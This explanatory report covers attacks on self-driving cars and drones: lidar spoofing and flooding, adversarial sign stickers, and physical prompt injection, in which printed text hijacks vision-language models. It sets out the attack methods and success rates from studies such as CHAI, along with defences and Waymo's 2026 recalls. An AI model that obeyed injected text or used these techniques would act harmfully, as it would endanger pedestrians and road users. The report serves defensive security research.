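Basu recommends separating the systems that control a car from its entertainment and other connected functions. Volkswagen relies on such a separation when it says that attackers can't reach the ID.4's driving controls. But in an automated vehicle, the computer that drives needs outside data, which may include maps, destinations, software updates and guidance from remote staff who help when the vehicle runs into difficulty. Engineers can't seal that computer off, so they have to decide which messages it may accept and what each one can change. A suggested route that the vehicle checks against its own sensors gives an attacker much less power than a direct steering command.

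The driving software is also allowed to control the steering and brakes at all times. Miller and Valasek had to forge messages from the Jeep's parking assistant, and the steering computer rejected them at high speed because the assistant is meant to steer only at low speed. A self-driving taxi's steering computer has to accept commands from the driving software at every speed. If an attacker controls that software, its commands will pass a check on who sent them, and only a separate limit on dangerous movements might stop those commands.

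A driver who notices something wrong can sometimes brake or pull over if the controls still respond. A robotaxi without a driver has to detect the problem itself or depend on remote staff, who may need the same mobile connection that the attacker has blocked or taken over. The vehicle therefore needs a way to stop safely without that connection.

Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan have already stopped all at once, and a malicious update to a fleet's shared software could do more than stop the vehicles. But an operator that owns its fleet avoids some of Volkswagen's difficulties, because it can keep every vehicle on the same version and does not have to wait for thousands of owners to install a fix.

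Researchers took over driving functions on the Jeep and the Leaf, showing that an intruder can get from a wireless connection to the steering. Both cars were built for human drivers, and neither case is evidence of a malicious takeover of a robotaxi in service. A robotaxi operator still has to block the same path while keeping its vehicles online. Unlike a company that has already sold its cars, the operator can take them all off the road until it has repaired a flaw.

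## Attacks on a self-driving car's sensors

An intruder who gets into a car through a carmaker's servers or a Bluetooth link exploits a flaw that engineers can fix. But they can't close off a sensor, because it has to take in light or radio waves from whatever is in front of the car, including anything an attacker puts there. Causing a collision is much harder than causing a false reading, and many attacks that work in a laboratory fail on a real car.

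### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records light, and a neural network detects cars, people and signs in the image. A single image does not directly measure distance, so the software estimates it from clues such as apparent size. An attacker can change what is in front of the camera or add to the light that reaches it. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) recounts an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs that a car classified as real. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared laser patterns that a camera picks up but people nearby cannot see.

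Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. Many car radars transmit continuously at a steadily rising frequency. The farther away an object is, the more the frequency has risen by the time its echo returns, so the radar can calculate the distance from the difference between the outgoing and incoming frequencies. An attacker who transmits a delayed imitation of the signal can make an object appear at the wrong distance. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), whose own experiments concern lidar, cites a low-cost attack from 2019 that falsified a radar's distance readings.

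Lidar fires short laser pulses and times their return. If the echo arrives after a delay Δt, the distance is

d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. A delay of 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means 30 metres, and each further nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. Every echo gives one point, and a full scan gives a "point cloud" in which software looks for objects. If an attacker's pulse is stronger than the true echo, the lidar may time that pulse instead and put the point in the wrong place.

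To make a false object appear closer than their own position, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. Suppose the attacker is 20 metres from the lidar. The lidar's pulse takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach them, and an immediate reply takes another 67 to return, so the false point appears at 20 metres. Delaying the reply makes the point appear further away. For the point to appear at 10 metres, the attacker's pulse has to reach the lidar 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, so the attacker has to send it at the moment of firing, before the lidar's pulse has reached them.

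### Adding a false object and hiding a real one

False lidar points have to form a pattern that the driving software recognises as an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that simply adding points had little effect on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used up to 200 false points and describes how a false car could hold a vehicle at a traffic light and block the junction. On a fast road, the false car could make the vehicle brake hard in front of other traffic.

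Hiding an object takes less precision than creating a false one. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses, so that the points on a pedestrian scatter to random distances or appear so close to the sensor that it discards them. The software then finds nothing shaped like a person. The attacker does not need to know when the lidar fires, but has to keep the flood going while the car approaches, whereas a false object may need to appear only for a moment.

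### When a hidden obstacle causes a collision

Whether hiding an obstacle does any harm depends on when the car finally detects it. Take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs about 26 metres to stop. If it first detects a stationary obstacle at distance d, and d is too short for it to stop, it hits the obstacle at

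v = √(15² − 2 × 6 × (d − 7.5))

| Obstacle first detected at | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 m | The car stops about 14 m short |
| 26.25 m | The car stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 20 m | Collision at about 31 km/h |
| 10 m | Collision at about 50 km/h |
| 7.5 m or less | Collision at the full 54 km/h |

To cause a collision, the attacker has to prevent detection until the car is within 26 metres, so hiding a pedestrian perfectly from 100 metres down to 40 metres is not enough. A single sighting before the 26-metre point may let the car brake in time. If an attack hides the obstacle in 96% of scans and its failures fall at random, it would hide the obstacle for ten scans in a row only about two-thirds of the time.

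A false obstacle can make the car brake on a clear road. One second of braking at 6 m/s² slows the car from 54 to about 32 km/h, and a driver close behind may not react quickly enough.

### Lidar attacks on newer sensors and moving cars

Nearly all early studies used the same lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine models from two generations. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16 from up to 10 metres away. That was enough to draw a realistic car, since a real one close ahead produces about 2,000 points. But of the seven lidars for which they report such measurements, they could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models vary the timing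 or form of their pulses, which made precise placement impossible.

Newer lidars removed much of the danger from false objects, but attackers could still hide real objects, which is more dangerous. The researchers' flooding attack could displace more than 5,000 points in a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to cover five cars.

These tests were at short range. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) explains that moving targets are harder to spoof because spoofing requires precise aim and continuous interaction with the sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a device that tracks a car by the infrared light the car's lidar emits. They tested it on a private road against a human-driven car with a lidar on its roof, making four runs at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h. The device stood two metres from the lane and ten metres from the pedestrian it was meant to hide.

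Against a newer lidar without coded pulses, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at that distance. The attack did no worse at higher speeds. The researchers estimated a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. Half a second for the car to react raises that to about 28 metres, so a car that detected the pedestrian only at 20 metres could not stop in time.

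At 60 km/h, the attack on a lidar with coded pulses had no visible effect at 20 to 30 metres. Its "success rate" there was 50%, but the software also missed the pedestrian in about half the measurements without an attack. At 40 to 50 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian every time, compared with a miss rate of 30% without it, but a car that detects someone at 40 metres can still stop.

The researchers also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when the attack made it detect a wall that wasn't there. It stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack lasted. These tests show that false lidar readings can affect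 a vehicle's braking. But the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, using an older sensor, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack would affect a robotaxi that also relies on cameras and radar.

The parts for the device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop another $11,400, though the researchers say cheaper electronics could replace the most expensive instrument. An attacker also needs a flat, straight stretch of road and must know the lidar's height. The researchers warned companies that use lidar before publishing, and acknowledged that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own defences.

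Many self-driving cars also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier ones or to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents what it calls the first practical spoofing attack on this function in self-driving vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cities and indoor spaces, where earlier versions often failed because there were many distinctive features. A car attacked this way could drift from its intended position even if it detected every obstacle correctly.

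### Printed patterns on signs and roads

An attack on a camera can be much cheaper, since it may need only a printed sticker. The difficulty is that the sign looks different from every distance and angle. A method called expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the pattern for many views at once:

minimise over δ: E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y* ) ]

Here x is an image of the sign and δ is the printed pattern. The function t randomly changes the view, such as its distance, angle or brightness. L is a penalty that is small when the model f gives the wrong answer y* the attacker wants, and E is the average over many such changes. A computer tries a pattern on many altered views, adjusts it to lower the average penalty, and repeats. A pattern that fools the model from only one spot has a high average penalty. Attackers can also limit the pattern to small patches and to colours that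 a printer can reproduce.

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used this approach on stop signs, in a method called RP2. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes RP2 among attacks that require full access to the model. It also lists a 2021 road version, in which a printed pattern resembling a dirty patch of road misleads software that keeps a car in its lane. The designers tested this version on recorded drives and in a simulator.

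Carmakers do not publish their AI models, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a different model and hope that it also fools the car's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car in real driving conditions. The result left open whether such signs would fool other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They recreated three published attack methods, including RP2, and used two publicly available AI models to design the patterns. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and AI model. They tested each combination three times by driving the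 car past the sign at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run and two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the patterns only had to transfer to other research models. The two successes still matter because an attacker who knows which car is vulnerable needs only a sticker. One of the successful attacks used RP2, which had transferred to other research models only 18.9% of the time. Tests on research models therefore overestimated how well some attacks would work on cars and underestimated others.

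Part of the explanation may be that most of the cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, and waited for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had it in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and each type of attack works 50% of the time at each chance, an attacker would hide a sign about once in a thousand attempts but make a false one appear 99.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

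Memory does not explain all of the failed attacks. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that missed the doctored stop sign did remember signs. Many patterns probably did not transfer to the carmakers' models.

The test measured whether a sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether a car ran through a junction. A robotaxi may also have the stop sign on its map, in which case hiding it from the camera would not be enough. A false sign or a doctored lane marking may be harder to check against a map, since roadworks change both. (A sign whose words a car reads correctly and then obeys is a separate problem.)

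### Randomised and coded pulses

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists lidar defences that researchers suggested in 2017, including firing pulses in random directions and varying the pulses' form. The researchers conceded that none met every requirement for a good defence. Manufacturers have since introduced similar features, mainly to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other.

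Varying the firing time works well against false objects. By the formula above, an attacker who mispredicts the pulse by 100 nanoseconds misplaces a false point by 15 metres, so they can't make the points look like a car. Varying the firing time does little against flooding, because the attacker wants the points to scatter.

Coded pulses, or "pulse fingerprinting", are a better defence against flooding. The lidar appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and to accept only echoes with the right gap. A flood can still get through by chance, with a probability that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimate as T/A, capped at 1, where T is the error in the gap that the lidar tolerates and A is the time between the attacker's pulses. Ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points on two lidars with this feature. A third lidar with the feature tolerated so much error in the gap that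 ordinary flooding worked.

The researchers got past the coding on the first two lidars by firing the most rapid pulses only while the lidar was scanning the target. In stationary tests, this removed 96% to 100% of the points across a 20-degree sector. But this method again requires the attacker to detect the lidar's own pulses, and the attacker's device often missed them on the road, which helps explain the weaker results against the moving car. Manufacturers could lower the tolerance or use more complicated codes, but extra pulses use more laser power, which either reduces the lidar's range or risks harming eyes.

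Some attacks on lidar do not rely on laser pulses. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to alter a lidar's output. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* proposes malware inside the lidar that an outside signal can activate. The attacker would first have to get the malware into the sensor, but checking incoming pulses would then offer no protection, because the sensor itself would be producing the false data.

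### Consistency over time

A car can also compare each scan with the ones before it. A pedestrian who was there a tenth of a second ago can't have vanished, and a parked car shouldn't appear from nowhere. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested how far this helps by simulating lidar attacks on 195 recorded drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They compared nine object detectors, some of which use several scans or combine lidar with a camera. Five of them show the pattern:

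| Detector | Input | False car accepted | Real car hidden, 20° attack | Real car hidden, 60° attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| CenterPoint-4f | Four scans | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | Eight scans | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| LoGoNet | Lidar and camera | 37% | 100% | 68% |

The false cars in the table stay in one place on the road and have 500 to 1,000 points. The wider hiding attack is less effective because it removes only 90% of the points in its sector.

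Using more scans made real cars harder to hide when the attack left some of their points, but helped little when it removed nearly all of them. Using more scans also made the detectors more likely to accept false cars. Zhang and colleagues found that the detectors give the newest scan far more weight than the earlier ones. In one test, attacking a single scan hid a car from CenterPoint-4f about 47% of the time, even though the previous three scans were clean.

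The researchers attribute the false cars partly to how detectors are trained. Developers often copy recorded cars into other scenes to give a detector more examples, and the resulting scenes can break the physical rules of a real scan, for instance by showing objects that should be hidden. A detector trained this way may learn to accept a car that does not fit its surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues added an early memory stage to one detector, it became slightly better at finding hidden cars but slightly worse at rejecting false ones.

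The false-car figures assume that an attacker can create a detailed false shape in the lidar's data, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could not do on newer lidars. The study that produced the figures used recorded drives, in which the cars could not brake or swerve in response, so it measured missed detections, not collisions. No one has yet repeated it with real lasers.

A stricter rule could make the car wait to brake until an object has appeared in several scans. At ten scans a second, waiting for five more scans adds half a second. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in that time, which raises the stopping distance in the earlier example from about 26 to 34 metres. The false cars in the simulation lasted 3.2 seconds, long enough to pass such a test.

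Checking lidar against a different kind of measurement is a more promising defense against attacks on the car's estimate of its position. Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. They report that this detects the spoofing accurately and limits drift in the position estimate. It can't reveal a pedestrian hidden by an attack, because inertial sensors measure only the car's own motion.

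### Combining sensors

A camera, a radar and a lidar work on different physical principles, so one laser or sticker is unlikely to fool all three. The benefit depends on how the car handles disagreement between them. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide an obstacle but only one to create a false obstacle. If the sensors have to agree before the car brakes, false obstacles become harder to create and real ones easier to hide.

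Most systems combine the evidence in a less clear-cut way, often with lidar as the main source. In the analysis in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a hidden object leads to a collision only if lidar dominates the combined result and the attack is nearly continuous at close range. In the *ATLAS* tests, the detector with a camera did little better than those without one. That may understate what the camera contributes, because Zhang and colleagues counted a car as hidden unless the detector placed a three-dimensional box closely around it. A camera could reveal an obstacle without locating it that precisely, and that might be enough reason to brake.

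Adding more lidars helps less than adding different types of sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so usually only one covers each part of the scene. They consider different types of sensor useful protection but far from sufficient. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes a coordinated attack on camera and lidar that could be used against systems that require the two to agree. The attacker has to make both false signals match in place and time, which is much harder than fooling either sensor alone.

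Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data that the car can detect. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes recovering the scene from the full record of incoming light, because the finished point cloud retains almost nothing useful. A simpler response, suggested by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, is to slow down as soon as the pattern appears. At 8 m/s, the car in the earlier example needs only about 9 metres to stop, so it can stop in time even if an obstacle stays hidden until it is 20 metres away. The car can therefore avoid a collision without knowing what is behind the interference, although the attacker can still hold up traffic.

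## Written signs that a vehicle obeys as instructions

A doctored stop sign works by making a car's software misread it. Some newer software for cars and drones uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene, and it can go wrong even when it reads a sign correctly. The model may treat words that a stranger has put in front of the camera as an instruction, much as Gemini did with the title of a calendar invitation.

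### Why vehicles have begun to use these models

Software that drives or flies a vehicle learns largely from recorded examples, so it tends to do worst in situations those examples rarely include, such as an odd road layout or a drone's forced landing in a city. Engineers can write rules only for the rare cases they think of. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* that developers hope vision-language models can supply common sense in such situations.

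The study tests attacks on three uses of these models. DriveLM, a research system for self-driving cars, gives the model six camera images and asks it a series of questions about the scene. The model then chooses an action such as "brake" or "turn left". CloudTrack helps a drone find a vehicle from a description. A detector picks out every car in view, and the model decides which one matches. In the third use, the model chooses the safer of two roofs for a drone's emergency landing.

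In cars, vision-language models mostly have a supporting role. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that the need for split-second responses limits the models' use in safety-critical control, so developers use them to describe road scenes or answer questions about those scenes. Waymo has said that its driving software includes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Drone owners can give such models a larger role, since several commercial drone controllers accept off-the-shelf models, as Burbano and colleagues note. Even a model that only gives advice can affect a vehicle's movement if the planning software acts on that advice.

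### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". In its threat model, the attacker puts text in view of the vehicle's camera, either on property they control, such as a roof, or on a display they can wipe afterwards. They never touch the vehicle or break into its software. They do not know how the model works inside, but they can send it test images and see its answers. They also know the standing instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model. This assumes a lot of knowledge about someone else's vehicle, but Burbano and colleagues say that such instructions often appear in product documents or leak out.

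Holding up a sign with an order on it often fails to change what a vehicle does. In one test, DriveLM, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, faced a crossing with pedestrians on it. The model correctly chose to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the model chose to go.

*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on tests of four models, for why a plain sign can fail. The model has to be able to read the text and then has to comply with it, and the sign can fail at either stage. The tests used text meant to get past a model's safety training, so the explanation may not fully apply to road scenes.

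CHAI searches for wording and appearance together:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ* ]

Here π is the attacker's choice of words and colours, and g adds the resulting sign to a picture Iᵢ of the scene. The model f receives the altered picture and the vehicle's usual question p. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the answer yᵢ* the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works.

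The search has two stages because there are too many possible phrases to test them all. First, a second language model generates short commands, using feedback on which ones failed, to build a list of about ten. Then an optimiser tests combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful, and concentrates its next round of candidates around them.

The text has to work from many positions, like a printed pattern on a road sign. Signs that the researchers designed for one view of a roof worked 84% of the time in that view but only 48% in new scenes. A sign designed for many views worked 73% of the time on the pictures used to design it and 71% on new ones.

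### What the signs achieved

Burbano and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. For DriveLM, they digitally added the signs to real street photographs, and for the drones, they used simulated cities. They used just over a hundred images in total.

| Task | Model | No sign | With sign, images used to design it | With sign, new images |
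|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The study's introduction and the university's announcement give a top figure of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but the highest average in the detailed results is 92.5%.

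The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on the new images when no sign was present. InternVL2.5 did so in a third of the driving scenes, so the sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave the attacker's answer without a sign and did so much more often with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates against GPT-4o on new images to the model's better reading of text, so an improvement in the model can help the attacker.

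Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with good colours but a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 6% of the time, while CHAI's phrases in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 73%. On CloudTrack, plain lettering alone worked 87% of the time. An optimised pattern without readable words succeeded only 10% of the time on the landing task, even when it covered most of the roof, though that test used a different model.

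Only the driving signs tell the vehicle what to do. The CloudTrack sign labels an ordinary car as a Santa Cruz police car, and one of the landing signs labels a cluttered roof as safe. In both cases, the model treats the false statement as true and then carries out its owner's task. A defence that looks for commands could therefore miss two of the three attacks.

The researchers also flew a simulated drone through complete landings, because answers to still pictures don't show whether a vehicle would reach the wrong place. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When the sign was on the other roof, it landed there, among debris, in 92% of runs, even as the camera's height and angle and the light changed.

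The researchers then printed signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They photographed the scene from the car's position, varying the light and the obstacle's position, and recorded each model's decisions. GPT-4o chose to go forward 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. The figures for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the danger of a collision, then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

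### An attacker who can't test the sign

Ling and colleagues, a separate team based mainly at Wuhan University, studied an attacker with less information. The attacker knows only public facts about the target system, such as its name, and can't query it or know what its user will ask. The attacker chooses a phrase that a substitute model can read reliably in many positions, then uses another model to estimate which part of the scene will draw the target's attention.

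The researchers tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of building interiors. In the city navigation task, the success rate was 98% for GPT-4o but 31% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 44% for a small Llama model. On a real ground vehicle that took driving commands from a model on a remote server, six models had average success rates ranging from 80% to 98%.

They counted a reply as a success if it contained a word the attacker wanted, such as "stop". This test is loose because a reply that mentioned the word while refusing the instruction would also count. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

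Distance and angle limited the attack on the real vehicle:

| Position of the text | Success rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% |
| 3 metres away | 82% |
| 5 metres away | 36% |
| Facing the camera | 93% |
| Turned 45° | 69% |
| Turned 60° | 12% |

At 60°, none of the six models followed the text more than 31% of the time, although Ling and colleagues call the attack "highly robust" to changes of angle. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second, so text of that size would become legible too late to affect the car's driving. An attacker could use a larger poster, since doubling its size roughly doubles the distance at which a camera can read it, but people would also be more likely to notice it.

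Other work supports the general finding. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, found that state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to text in their surroundings, particularly when they give directions or judge whether something is safe. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26%. But *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found large differences between models, so a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the model in a particular vehicle. These studies also ran different experiments from CHAI, so they support its finding less strongly than an independent repeat would.

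CHAI and the study by Ling and colleagues both used small vehicles at low speed, not commercial robotaxis, and let a general-purpose model decide whether to move. A robotaxi also has other sensors and detailed maps, and its software may refuse to drive into an obstacle whatever a language model recommends. Neither study tested whether this would stop the attack. The answer depends on which part of the software can override the others.

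### What happens when a vehicle ignores text

Burbano and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none of them: filters for text in images and in the model's answers, training models to resist such signs, and mathematical guarantees against changes to a small part of an image.

Ling and colleagues tested two defences, each in a strict and a loose form. The first instructed the model to ignore text in its surroundings, and the second used text-recognition software to cover words in the image before it reached the model. All four versions reduced the attack's success. Covering every word worked best, but the vehicle then lost the information on genuine signs. The loose version covered only words from a prepared list, and the attack often got past it because the attacker's wording need not look malicious.

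An operator could have vehicles ignore all written signs in a warehouse that never uses them to give instructions. Doing the same on a public road could be dangerous, because a temporary sign may be the only warning that a bridge is closed.

### The cost of not obeying

Police officers wave traffic through red lights, and road crews close lanes that a map still shows as open. Drivers have to follow these directions even when they contradict the posted rules. Waymo had difficulties in 2026 when its robotaxis failed to follow them.

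Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which meant changing the cars' software and restricting where they drive. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

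The robotaxi had recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, but no longer treated it as in force once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had filed a recall over a similar fault the year before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said its fix was in place, and the regulator is investigating whether the fix failed. Waymo finished updating its cars for the hand-signal problem on 6 November 2026.

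The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In one, on 5 November, three robotaxis drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a robotaxi in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris ahead. No sign announces a traffic break, and Hogan recalls that he didn't recognise the first one he met, but slowed down and stayed behind. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars,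 and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

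An earlier repair had not been enough. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in the summer, after six in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and seven near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. According to the regulator's notice, the cars sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The software therefore has to give a closure the right weight as well as recognise it.

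None of these incidents involved an attacker. The obvious remedy is to make cars quicker to follow cones, signs and gestures, but that also makes them easier for an impostor to direct. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Someone in a reflective jacket can fool human drivers in the same way, but drivers differ from one another more than cars running the same software do, so a trick that works on one driver may not work on the next.

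### How a vehicle could check a direction

A vehicle doesn't need the same proof for every direction. Let p be the probability that a direction is genuine, A the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and B the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less expected harm when

p × A > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (A + B)

If ignoring a genuine order to stop does 100 times as much harm as obeying a false one, which usually causes only a delay, the vehicle should stop whenever there is more than about a 1% chance that the order is real. For an order to drive through a red light, the harms may be reversed, and the vehicle should then obey only if the order is at least 99% likely to be real. The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, but the difference between the two thresholds is large enough to justify separate rules for orders that restrict a vehicle and orders that lift a restriction.

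An order to stop should stay in force until someone lifts it. In the May crash, the junction wrongly appeared clear on the robotaxi's cameras. The officer may have had a better view, so the camera picture was not a good reason to move. The vehicle also needs a way to detect that the order has ended, or it could wait indefinitely after the officer has left.

An order to go can override a traffic rule, but it doesn't show that the way is clear. If separate software prevents the car from driving towards a person or obstacle, whatever the vision-language model outputs, a sign that reads "Proceed" can't send the car into pedestrians its sensors have detected. The same software would have kept CHAI's small car from hitting the robot in front of it. It would not help if a false direction sent the vehicle down an empty road that ended at a collapsed bridge.

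Making a vehicle easy to stop also has risks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, notes that false but plausible warnings can keep a robot stopped or distracted. Someone could similarly block a street by using a few signs to stop robotaxis, and a stationary car can be dangerous on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station.

#### Signed messages and other evidence

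For riskier directions, the vehicle could ask for a digital signature, as cars already do for software updates. An officer's device would send a short message giving the location, the permitted movement and an expiry time, signed with a secret key. The vehicle would check the signature, then confirm that it was at the stated location and that the message had not expired. The location and time checks would stop an attacker from reusing a recorded message at another junction or on another day. A stolen device would still work until its owner reported the theft and the authorities cancelled its key.

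Burbano and colleagues object that authentication requires a known set of trusted people. A household can list who may command its smart speaker, but on a street or in a disaster zone a vital warning may come from a stranger. A passer-by who runs towards traffic to warn of a crash has no key. A vehicle therefore can't ignore every direction that lacks a digital signature, though it could stop for the passer-by and still require a signature, or other strong evidence, before it drives through a red light.

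Police and road authorities could also send notices of closures and traffic breaks directly to robotaxi companies. The Highway Patrol's lack of contact with Waymo suggests that a notice could have helped on 6 November. Notices don't reach the car through its camera, so an attacker with a printed sign would also have to forge a notice. But officers often have to improvise, so a car can't assume that a closure is false just because no notice has arrived.

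If no signature or notice confirms a sign, the vehicle can check whether the surrounding scene matches it. A real closure usually has cones, workers and parked vehicles, and other drivers respond to it. An attacker can imitate all of these, but staging a roadblock takes more effort and attracts more attention than taping up a sheet of paper.

The vision-language model is poorly suited to making this judgement alone. In a small test of four models, Ling and colleagues gave each the name Nova and showed it an order to abandon its task. Two obeyed when the order named nobody, none when it was addressed to Bob, and all four when it was addressed to Nova. The models treated the name as proof of the sender's authority, although anyone can learn a product's name. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also lists signs that exploit a model's deference to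 apparent authority. The vehicle could instead use ordinary software to check signatures and notices, and let the model only describe what it sees.

If a car still can't determine what to do, it can stop and request help from remote staff, who can look through its cameras or call the police. This takes time and a working connection, and it works better for a single closed lane than for an emergency that stops hundreds of cars at once.

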